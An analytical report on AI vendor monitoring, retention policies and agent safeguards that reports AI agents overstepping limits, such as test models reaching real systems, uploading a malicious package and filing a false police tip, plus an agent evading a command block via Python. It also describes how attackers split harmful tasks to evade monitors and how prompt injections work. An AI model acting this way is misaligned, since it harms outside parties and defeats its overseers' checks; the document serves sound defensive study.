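Under a zero data retention agreement, a vendor agrees to keep nothing after answering a request. Anthropic offers this for eligible API use, including Claude Code with a business's API key, and has a separate version for Claude Code on Enterprise accounts. The Enterprise session transcripts don't cover local sessions under such an agreement. A business can therefore use Anthropic's own harness and leave Anthropic with no lasting record of most of its conversations.

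There are exceptions. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. The employer's agreement also doesn't cover an employee who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account. And if a business leaves Claude Code's metrics on, Anthropic may keep usage statistics.

Session labels are much less useful without stored text. In the payment example, a safety system could still examine the main agent's 24th request with its earlier turns, because they arrive together. It could compare that request with what a subagent had sent ten minutes earlier only if someone had stored the subagent's conversation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero-data-retention customers assess each interaction individually, and that some serious risks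 may become visible only across several interactions.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, which took effect on June 9, 2026, addressed this problem, but the company's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated businesses found it difficult to use models on these terms. Some handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports and have rules about who may read them. If another company starts storing their data, they may also have to update contracts and notify their own customers.

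Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, is a compromise in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of the traffic and send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find staff to handle the warnings. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall, and promised eligible customers zero data retention on two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, until the system was ready. For those customers, Anthropic accepted the loss of visibility that its 30-day rule was meant to prevent.

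OpenAI is developing something similar, called Private Safety Processing, which it began testing in August. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI says customers who combine it with zero data retention have to set up storage that they control.

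Neither system appears to require confining a model to its vendor's own harness. Anthropic plans to support its safeguards in Claude Code, on its API platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they work as described, a company will be able to look for patterns across a month of requests from a third-party harness. The harness's labels could make those patterns easier to find, but the company can search a month of requests only if the storage agreement lets it keep them that long.

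Even when Anthropic holds the data, it limits its employees' access. For businesses whose data it keeps under the 30-day rule, Anthropic states that no employee can read their conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Its *Access Transparency* also lets customers see when reviewers have read their content, although it doesn't report processing by automated systems. Anthropic may therefore hold a full transcript that no employee has read or is allowed to read.

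### Telemetry settings and cloud providers

Claude Code has separate settings that let a user turn off its automatic reports, its error reports, and the extra headers about tool times and subagent types. The server that runs the model still receives the conversation, but the vendor loses information about how the harness is working, which is part of what it hopes to gain by requiring people to use the harness.

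The change is larger when a customer runs Claude Code through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic doesn't receive the conversation, and by default it doesn't receive Claude Code's metrics or error reports. Claude Code also omits the extra headers unless the customer asks for them, and the Enterprise transcripts don't cover these sessions. Claude Code still sends Anthropic a few things. For instance, before fetching a web page, it normally sends only the site's hostname, which Anthropic checks against a list of unsafe sites. Users can turn that check off too.

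Anthropic probably has its most complete records on people with personal subscriptions. They cannot get zero data retention, and Anthropic keeps their data for five years if they let it train models on that data and 30 days if they don't, according to its documentation from May 2026. The rule tying subscriptions to Claude Code also affects these people most. But if Anthropic let them use OpenCode with their subscriptions, it could apply the same retention periods and might lose only Claude Code's session labels and automatic reports.

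Anthropic's retention period for ordinary business conversations is less clear. The May documentation gave 30 days as the standard period for commercial customers. By December, Anthropic described conversation content on its API as "not retained by default", except for the models under the 30-day rule. The policy may have changed, or the two documents may cover different parts of the service. The difference matters when comparing the two channels because a label on an API request is of little use to an investigator if the request is no longer stored.

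### Mostly software

Claude Code gives Anthropic whole sessions, but people overwhelmingly use it to write software. In the API sample, software accounted for nearly half of tool calls, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few percent. The February study's best evidence about how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, and Anthropic warns that this evidence may not apply elsewhere. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works before releasing it. Checking a legal or medical answer may take as much expertise as writing it.

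The sample of API calls has its own bias towards programming. It consists of individual actions, so a coding task with 60 tool calls is 60 times as likely to appear as a task with one. Anthropic also left out groups of calls that came from too few customers, which protects their privacy but may hide rare uses.

Anthropic has been adding first-party products for other kinds of work. Its Enterprise transcripts now include agents in a web browser, in Microsoft and Google office software, and in the workplace chat program Slack. These products may eventually give it a more varied set of whole sessions, but they won't cover a bank or an airline that builds a customer-service agent into its own website. Such a company will normally use the API, because its customers can't be expected to contact it through Claude Code.

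## Turning logs into detection of misuse and misbehavior

Large vendors have far too many sessions for people to read, so they use software to pick out a small share of them for closer attention. Records from a first-party harness improve detection if they help that software find more harmful sessions or wrongly flag fewer harmless ones.

### From a record to a decision

Suppose a user asks an agent to check forty servers for known security flaws. A classifier reads the request, perhaps with some of the surrounding conversation, and scores how suspicious it looks. If the score passes the vendor's threshold, the system flags the request. A reviewer, either a person or a more capable model, then looks at more of the record and decides whether anything is wrong. Finally, the vendor may do nothing, warn the user, block the request or suspend the account.

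The user in this example might be a criminal or might own the servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point about a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it. A classifier given only the request has little evidence of the user's intent. The rest of the session might reveal it, for instance if the user had earlier asked how to keep the servers' owner from noticing.

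The order of these steps can vary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors its internal tests for models trying to escape the test environment. When it detects an attempt, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so human review comes last. Anthropic also runs monitors over finished transcripts, which can detect problems only after they happen.

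### Why false alarms matter so much

Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless ones. In a made-up example, a vendor has 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get about 10,000 false flags along with 90 true ones.

Now suppose the vendor gives the classifier the whole session instead of a single request, and this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% without changing the catch rate.

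| | One request at a time | Whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Review time at ten minutes per flag | About 1,680 hours | About 180 hours |

Reviewers working from single requests would read about 112 flagged sessions for each harmful one, compared with about 12 if they worked from whole sessions. The difference affects accuracy as well as workload, because a reviewer who has just cleared a hundred harmless sessions may well clear the harmful one too. Increasing the number of harmful sessions the original classifier catches from 90 to 99 would help reviewers much less, because they would still have 10,000 false flags to read.

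In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during testing. A first scan, which looked only for signs of internet access such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so in practice a search this wide depends on the judgment of another model.

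The example assumes that session context cuts false alarms tenfold, which is a strong assumption. Several groups have measured the effect of extra context, using attacks designed to make single requests look innocent.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors catch this within a single conversation. They took 582 harmful tasks, each already split into three to thirteen requests, and had a model simulate the agent's side of the conversation, including tool results. They also included 583 harmless conversations and allowed each monitor to wrongly flag up to 10% of these. Monitors given the whole conversation so far caught 94% to 96% of the harmful tasks, compared with 78% for a monitor given only the agent's latest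 message.

This is strong evidence that context helps, although one model wrote all the conversations and real attackers may be more inventive. It is weaker evidence for restricting models to their vendors' harnesses, because a vendor usually receives most of this context through its API too. The harness's labels would matter more if the attacker split the task among subagents with separate conversations.

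The monitors did much worse on timing. In one of the conversations, at message 14 the agent drafts a fake email to steal passwords, at message 25 it commits to sending the email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the completion of the attacker's goal. The best monitor timed its flags well in only about half of the harmful conversations, and one that judged the overall intent of the conversation did so in 17%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early.

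Early flags are sometimes useful, but when the researchers looked at 21 of them, many were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened at all. The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the model had refused the harmful request. A vendor that blocked work because of such flags would interrupt many people, and some of them might take their work elsewhere.

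What the monitor looks for can matter more than how much it sees. Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. A monitor that read the whole conversation for harmful intent did barely better than chance at telling these attacks from harmless conversations. When the researchers gave it the same record but told it to judge the agent's current action instead, it was nearly perfect.

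#### Across one user's sessions

A more careful attacker can use a new session for each piece of a harmful task. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried this on nine models with two harmful tasks, including assembling a phishing kit. In one session, the model made a copy of a company's login page with a "demo" banner on it. In another it drafted a password-reset email, and in a later one it removed the banner. On average, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the attacker put everything in one prompt, 26% when the pieces came one after another in the same conversation, and 37% when each piece went to a new session.

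The detector Magnet keeps an inventory of attack components for each user. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. A model checks the output of every session against this list and adds any components it finds to the user's inventory. The system flags the user once the inventory covers enough of an attack. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, so an attacker can't hide the evidence among ordinary work. In 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%.

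Magnet probably raised more false alarms too. Isak and Dressman describe their test set as balanced. If about half of it consisted of attacks, their results imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless cases, compared with 1.8% for the detector that judged sessions separately. In this study, then, more context increased the share of attacks caught but did not produce the drop in false alarms assumed in the worked example.

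A longer log can make detection worse. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports results on a benchmark that includes 26 attacks spread over several sessions. A model judging each session separately caught 14 of them, while a model given the full log caught 13. In six cases, the model caught the attack from a single session but missed it in the full log, where everything else diluted the suspicious part. A model given selected extracts caught 19. With only 26 attacks, the difference between 13 and 14 is too small to be meaningful, but the gain from selecting extracts is more substantial.

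Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found something similar a year earlier in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. This improved detection considerably with the larger of the two models they tried, but only slightly with the smaller. Attackers could still increase false alarms by mixing in large numbers of harmless requests.

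All this assumes the vendor knows which sessions belong to the same person. An attacker can open several accounts, though Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details, internet addresses or device fingerprints might be harder to vary. A vendor already has the payment details and internet addresses of its API customers. A first-party harness could perhaps add a device fingerprint, but would have to collect it on a machine the attacker controls.

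#### Across many accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack that hides a cybersecurity task by splitting it across accounts. Only a supervising model is given the goal, and it assigns small jobs, described as ordinary engineering, to stronger agents. On a set of hard tasks, the supervising model solved none alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught one that split a task within a single conversation.

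Their defense groups conversations by the similarity of their text. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether the conversations belong to one campaign. With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, this defense caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, while a standard monitor with a similar false-alarm rate caught 75%. With a hundred times as much, the defense caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%. The ratio of harmless to harmful traffic is likely to be far higher in real use.

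These experiments also give the most direct measure of how far context can reduce false alarms. When set to catch 85% of campaigns in the larger traffic, the standard monitor wrongly blocked 9.0% of harmless conversations, while the new system blocked 4.3%, so context roughly halved the false alarms. The same reduction in the invented example would still leave reviewers with 5,000 false flags, and fewer than 2% of all flags would be correct.

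The false-alarm rates in all this research would also produce far more flags than a large vendor's human reviewers could check. A rate of 4.3% on 10 million sessions would mean 430,000 false flags. The studies show that wider context helps a monitor rank suspicious activity, but not that a vendor could find 100 harmful sessions in 10 million with a manageable amount of review.

None of the studies tested the extra information a first-party harness supplies, such as subagent labels. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues needed only the text of the conversations, which a vendor can get from its API if its retention agreements allow. In two months of testing, six people with full access to the system found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack over several of the method's groups. The researchers improved the grouping in response. A session label could keep the pieces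 of one session together despite such changes, but it wouldn't connect sessions started from separate accounts.

### Attackers inside Claude Code

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic discovered the operation only after the data had been stolen. It then banned the accounts and built a classifier to look for similar activity, which may catch later attackers.

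Anthropic disclosed a second case in November 2025. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty targets worldwide and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude they were doing defensive security testing. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues use the case to illustrate a split attack. An outside program divided the operation into innocent-looking jobs, such as mapping a system or validating credentials, and Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

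Both groups of attackers were using the vendor's own harness, so confinement would not have kept them out. Anthropic still didn't stop either operation before the attackers had broken into real organizations. It did find them, and the November investigation depended on comparing sessions, which is easier when requests carry session labels. Anthropic might have done just as well with stored API requests and account records, but there is no matching case in a third-party harness to compare.

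Disclosed cases also can't show what share of attacks a vendor catches, because nobody can count the attacks it missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. A long list of such operations could mean that detection is improving or that more people are attempting misuse.

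### Codex, the API and a missing comparison

OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards differ between the API and Codex. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity in both. In Codex, strikes and identity checks apply to individual accounts, but an API customer that supplies no safety identifiers may temporarily lose access for its whole organization. The customer can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

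For API customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests that look suspicious, sometimes partway through an answer. This makes sense if little history is stored for later review, but it means OpenAI decides with less evidence. It might cut off the honest security tester from the earlier example in the middle of a scan that a reviewer with the full session would have allowed.

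These differences come mainly from whom OpenAI can identify and what it is allowed to store. They aren't evidence that either set of checks works better. OpenAI expects its API safeguards to affect only "a small portion of traffic", which could mean a thousand or a hundred thousand out of 10 million sessions.

Nobody appears to have published detection rates for the same model in both its vendor's harness and the API. This is the most important gap in the evidence for confinement. A vendor could fill it fairly easily by running the same harmful and harmless tasks through both and reporting the detection and false-alarm rates for each.

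The closest substitute comes from Anthropic, which tested several of its checks on the same three incidents in September 2026. In each incident, a Claude model in a cybersecurity exercise had attacked real systems because a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. The exercises had run without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the company checked afterwards what those safeguards would have done.

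The cybersecurity classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. The safeguards attached to the model therefore did at least as well as those attached to the harness, which is some evidence against the claim that detection needs a first-party harness. However, three incidents are a very small sample, and all of them looked like cyberattacks, which the cybersecurity classifiers are designed to catch. The auto-mode classifiers have to deal with many other kinds of dangerous action.

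Anthropic also tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. In that case, the extra material in the record misled the monitor, which accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

### When the vendor's own agents misbehave

Vendors have the most control over agents they run themselves, for testing or internal work. If controlling the harness were enough to detect misbehavior promptly, vendors should notice it first in these agents.

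Anthropic took months to find one of its own incidents, although the evidence was in its records. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for an outside investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

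Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts less serious cases into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a fee or an access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had done minimal harm.

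Most of these actions don't look much like attacks. A monitor designed to detect stolen passwords could easily miss a shortened link, and web agents routinely submit forms.

The best-known case shows how much a judgment can depend on facts outside the log. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a made-up tip, presenting itself as someone who might know about one of the murders.

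A monitor reading this session would have seen an agent make up a task, as instructed, and complete it. To recognize the problem, the monitor would also have had to notice that the site was real, that the police might act on the tip, and that a grieving family was involved. A rule against submitting forms to government websites would have caught the tip without this understanding, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

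CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the authorities criticized the company for taking two months to report it. A delay like this can include time spent finding the problem, investigating it and deciding whom to tell, and better detection would shorten only the first. Still, the police did not learn that the tip was false until October, even though Anthropic had chosen the task and was running its own model.

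In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

Outsiders can also catch misbehavior directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic's assessment followed in October. The institute could report the incident because it had observed the runs itself. If it had been required to use a harness that sent the full record only to Anthropic, it would have had to ask Anthropic for the evidence.

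## Stopping an agent before or during a harmful action

An agent can be stopped at many points, from removing a dangerous tool before the work starts to suspending the account afterwards. Most of these interventions do not require the harness to come from the model's maker.

| Intervention | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Withholding a tool | Any harness, or only the vendor's server if the tool runs there |
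| Sandbox and network limits | Any harness, or the operating system or container around it |
| Human approval | Any harness that pauses before acting |
| Automated review of an action | Any harness that pauses before acting, and a model to do the review |
| Interruption | The harness, to stop a running command. The vendor's server can refuse the model's next step |
| Switching to a weaker model | Only the server that runs the model |
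| Suspension | Only the server that runs the model |
| Forced update | The maker of the harness |

A vendor's own harness might still do some of these things better than other harnesses do.

### Tools, sandboxes and network limits

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme, an open-source program that works with many companies' models. They gave the agents ordinary programming tasks but planted malicious instructions in project files and other material. They measured how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred and how much of the legitimate work the agents completed. They tested each protection on its own set of tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the protections.

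A list of forbidden commands cut the attacker's success rate from 41.7% to 1.3%. The agents also completed slightly more of their legitimate work, partly because some no longer spoiled their reports by copying a secret signing key into them. A list of permitted commands was less effective, cutting the rate from 98.1% to 50.0%. In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run a malicious checking program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the permitted list.

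Cutting off network access reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of work completed from 90.9% to 66.4%. Nearly all the lost work needed the network, for example to download a software package.

Codex cuts off the network by default and lets the agent edit files only in the current workspace. OpenAI says that on a user's computer, Codex enforces these limits with features built into macOS and Linux. Other harnesses can use the same features. When Zhu and colleagues restricted where agents could write files, the attacks they tested stopped completely in both Codex and gptme. In Claude Code, 39 of 40 attack effects occurred with or without the setting they tried.

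Users also have to turn on many protections themselves. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 harnesses for ten security features and confirmed 205 instances of them. One feature, automatic approval, weakens protection. Excluding it leaves 175 instances, 83 of which were off until the user enabled them.

### Asking a person first

Experienced Claude Code users are less likely to approve each action individually. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Or people who like working this way may be more likely to keep using Claude Code.

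People who do get approval prompts rarely refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high rate is expected, but Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

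The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to catch most dangerous commands.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is a problem with the job people are given. Users have to follow a long stream of actions that often come faster than anyone could review them, while also doing their own work. The paper adds that relying on automation can erode the skills people need to notice its mistakes. People do seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger. When Claude Code asks users to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

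Any harness can show an approval prompt or a plan. A vendor's harness has no obvious advantage here, because these checks fail mainly when users don't pay attention to them.

### Having a model review each action

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review, but sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a classifier. Interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

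Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first decides quickly and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A blocked agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

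Codex's equivalent, auto-review, relies more on the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. However, the reviewer never sees harmful actions inside the sandbox, such as deleting the wrong files in the project.

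The published error rates vary enormously with the test.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately hard requests, such as canceling "my stale job" when similarly named jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions. Auto mode's classifier never reviewed 51 of those because they were edits to files inside the project, but it also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review.

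| System | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions by Anthropic's employees | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Auto mode | Synthetic data thefts | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Auto mode | The commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous tasks from Ji and colleagues | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
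| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7%, or 9.8% with deletion and data tampering included | Not reported |

The table can't show which company's reviewer is better, because the reviewers were tested differently. The 17% figure is more realistic than most of the others because it comes from real mistakes by Claude, but it is based on only about nine misses. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with the 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it in the spring. The 81% is best read as evidence that vague requests are risky.

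Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the tester study only weakly, because flagged sessions aren't typical and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

#### Reviewers from outside the vendor

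The reviewer doesn't have to come from the company that made the model or the harness. Zhu and colleagues had a separate Qwen model handle approval requests in all six harnesses. This review cut the attacker's success rate from 95.6% to 29.2%, but it also cut the share of work completed from 95.4% to 77.1%.

The attacker's success rate varied widely between harnesses, even though the model and reviewer stayed the same. With review on, it was 81.7% in Codex, 45.0% in gptme, 43.3% in Claude Code, 3.3% in Gemini CLI and zero in Qwen Code. This may be because some harnesses request approval for far fewer actions than others. Qwen Code's agents completed only half of their work, but Gemini CLI's agents completed 94.6% of theirs with an attack success rate nearly as low.

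Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, improved on auto mode's classifier by replacing it with a system called Caper. They point out that a command's text may not reveal what it does. For example, `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file in the project. Caper therefore runs each command in an isolated container with no network. A model then reads a summary of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

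Researchers connected the reviewer Caper to Claude Code through a hook. On 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool concealed something destructive, harm fell from 62.7% with auto mode to 6.9% with Caper. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both reviewers ran on an OpenAI model, so these figures don't measure the classifier that Anthropic's customers get. But they show that outsiders can improve the protection in a vendor's harness if the vendor lets them attach their own reviewer.

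Caper can't recall an email or restore a record on a remote server, so the container has no network access. An attacker could also write a program that is harmless during the trial run but causes harm later. The tests didn't include an attacker trying to get around Caper.

OpenAI has published the code for auto-review, so makers of other harnesses can study or adapt it. Auto mode requires Claude Code, but customers can use it with models bought through Amazon Bedrock and other cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's servers also scan tool results for hidden instructions. They could in principle do the same for a third-party harness, which has to send them those results anyway.

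### Stopping work already under way

When prevention fails, someone has to notice the problem and interrupt the agent, and this may be getting harder. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Fewer unnecessary prompts are welcome, but each prompt also gave the user a chance to see what the agent was doing.

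A harness can stop a command running on the user's machine. The vendor's server can't, but it can refuse the agent's next request to the model, which works with any harness because the agent can't continue without the model. OpenAI stops suspicious tasks this way in its API. However, a command can keep running after the request that produced it has ended. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queue deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode blocked the commands before they ran. If they had run, refusing the agent's next request wouldn't have canceled the queued deletions.

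The server can also send a suspicious user's requests to a weaker model. This could be useful when the vendor suspects misuse but isn't sure, because an honest user can keep working and an attacker gets less help. It makes less sense when the agent itself has made a mistake, because a less capable model could make things worse if it took over, for example, a half-finished database repair.

Suspending an account is more drastic, and the vendor can also do it from the server alone. On the API, a suspension can cut off a whole organization because of one user.

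Controlling the harness helps a vendor most by letting it force updates. If Anthropic finds a flaw in Claude Code's permission checks, it can write the fix and require users to install it. If the flaw is in OpenCode, Anthropic has to wait for OpenCode's developers to fix it. It could refuse requests from old versions in the meantime, but a program can misreport its version. Protections on the server, such as the scan for hidden instructions, don't require users to update anything.

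### Separating the model from the harness

A harness can seem more effective than it is because the model running in it is safer, and vendors often improve both at once. OpenAI, for example, noticed that its Codex models were more likely to try destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to the Codex command-line program telling the model to ask the user about such conflicts.

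OpenAI built a test of whether the model had become better at preserving users' work. Training would help in any harness because it changes the model. The added instructions help only in Codex, though another developer could write similar ones. Both arrived in the same release, so comparing GPT-5.3-Codex in the new Codex with an older model in the old Codex can't separate their effects. Separating them would require testing the new model with and without the instructions.

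An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs comes closer. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, with each company's permission checks on and off.

| Model and harness | Attacks that succeeded with checks off | With automated review on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, a real gain from the harness. Claude's much better result came almost entirely from the model. Attacks on it hardly ever succeeded even with the checks off, so the zero is very little evidence of how well auto mode works. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

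The harness mattered more in a study of agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. With permission checks off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another. Within a single harness, the largest gap between models was 15.9 percentage points.

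On a matched set of tasks, Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time when the user's prompt didn't spell out what the agent was allowed to do, and never when it did.

### Is a vendor's own harness safer?

In tests by Qu and colleagues, the safest harness was OpenHands, a third-party one. It overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. OpenHands tends to ask before continuing, while the vendors' harnesses rely more on permission checks, which were off in these tests. The study shows that OpenHands has a more cautious basic design, but not that it would overstep less than Claude Code in auto mode.

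Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared ten combinations of model and harness in the HarnessAudit benchmark. Seven used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with many companies' models. The other three used Claude Code or Codex with their makers' own models. The 210 tasks came from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Most involved teams of agents with rules about which tools and files each agent could use and what information they could share.

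The overall score multiplies an agent's compliance with these rules by its task performance, so the agent can't make up for frequent violations by finishing more tasks.

| Harness | Model | Kept to the rules | Task completion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
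| OpenClaw | GLM 5V Turbo | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.6 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

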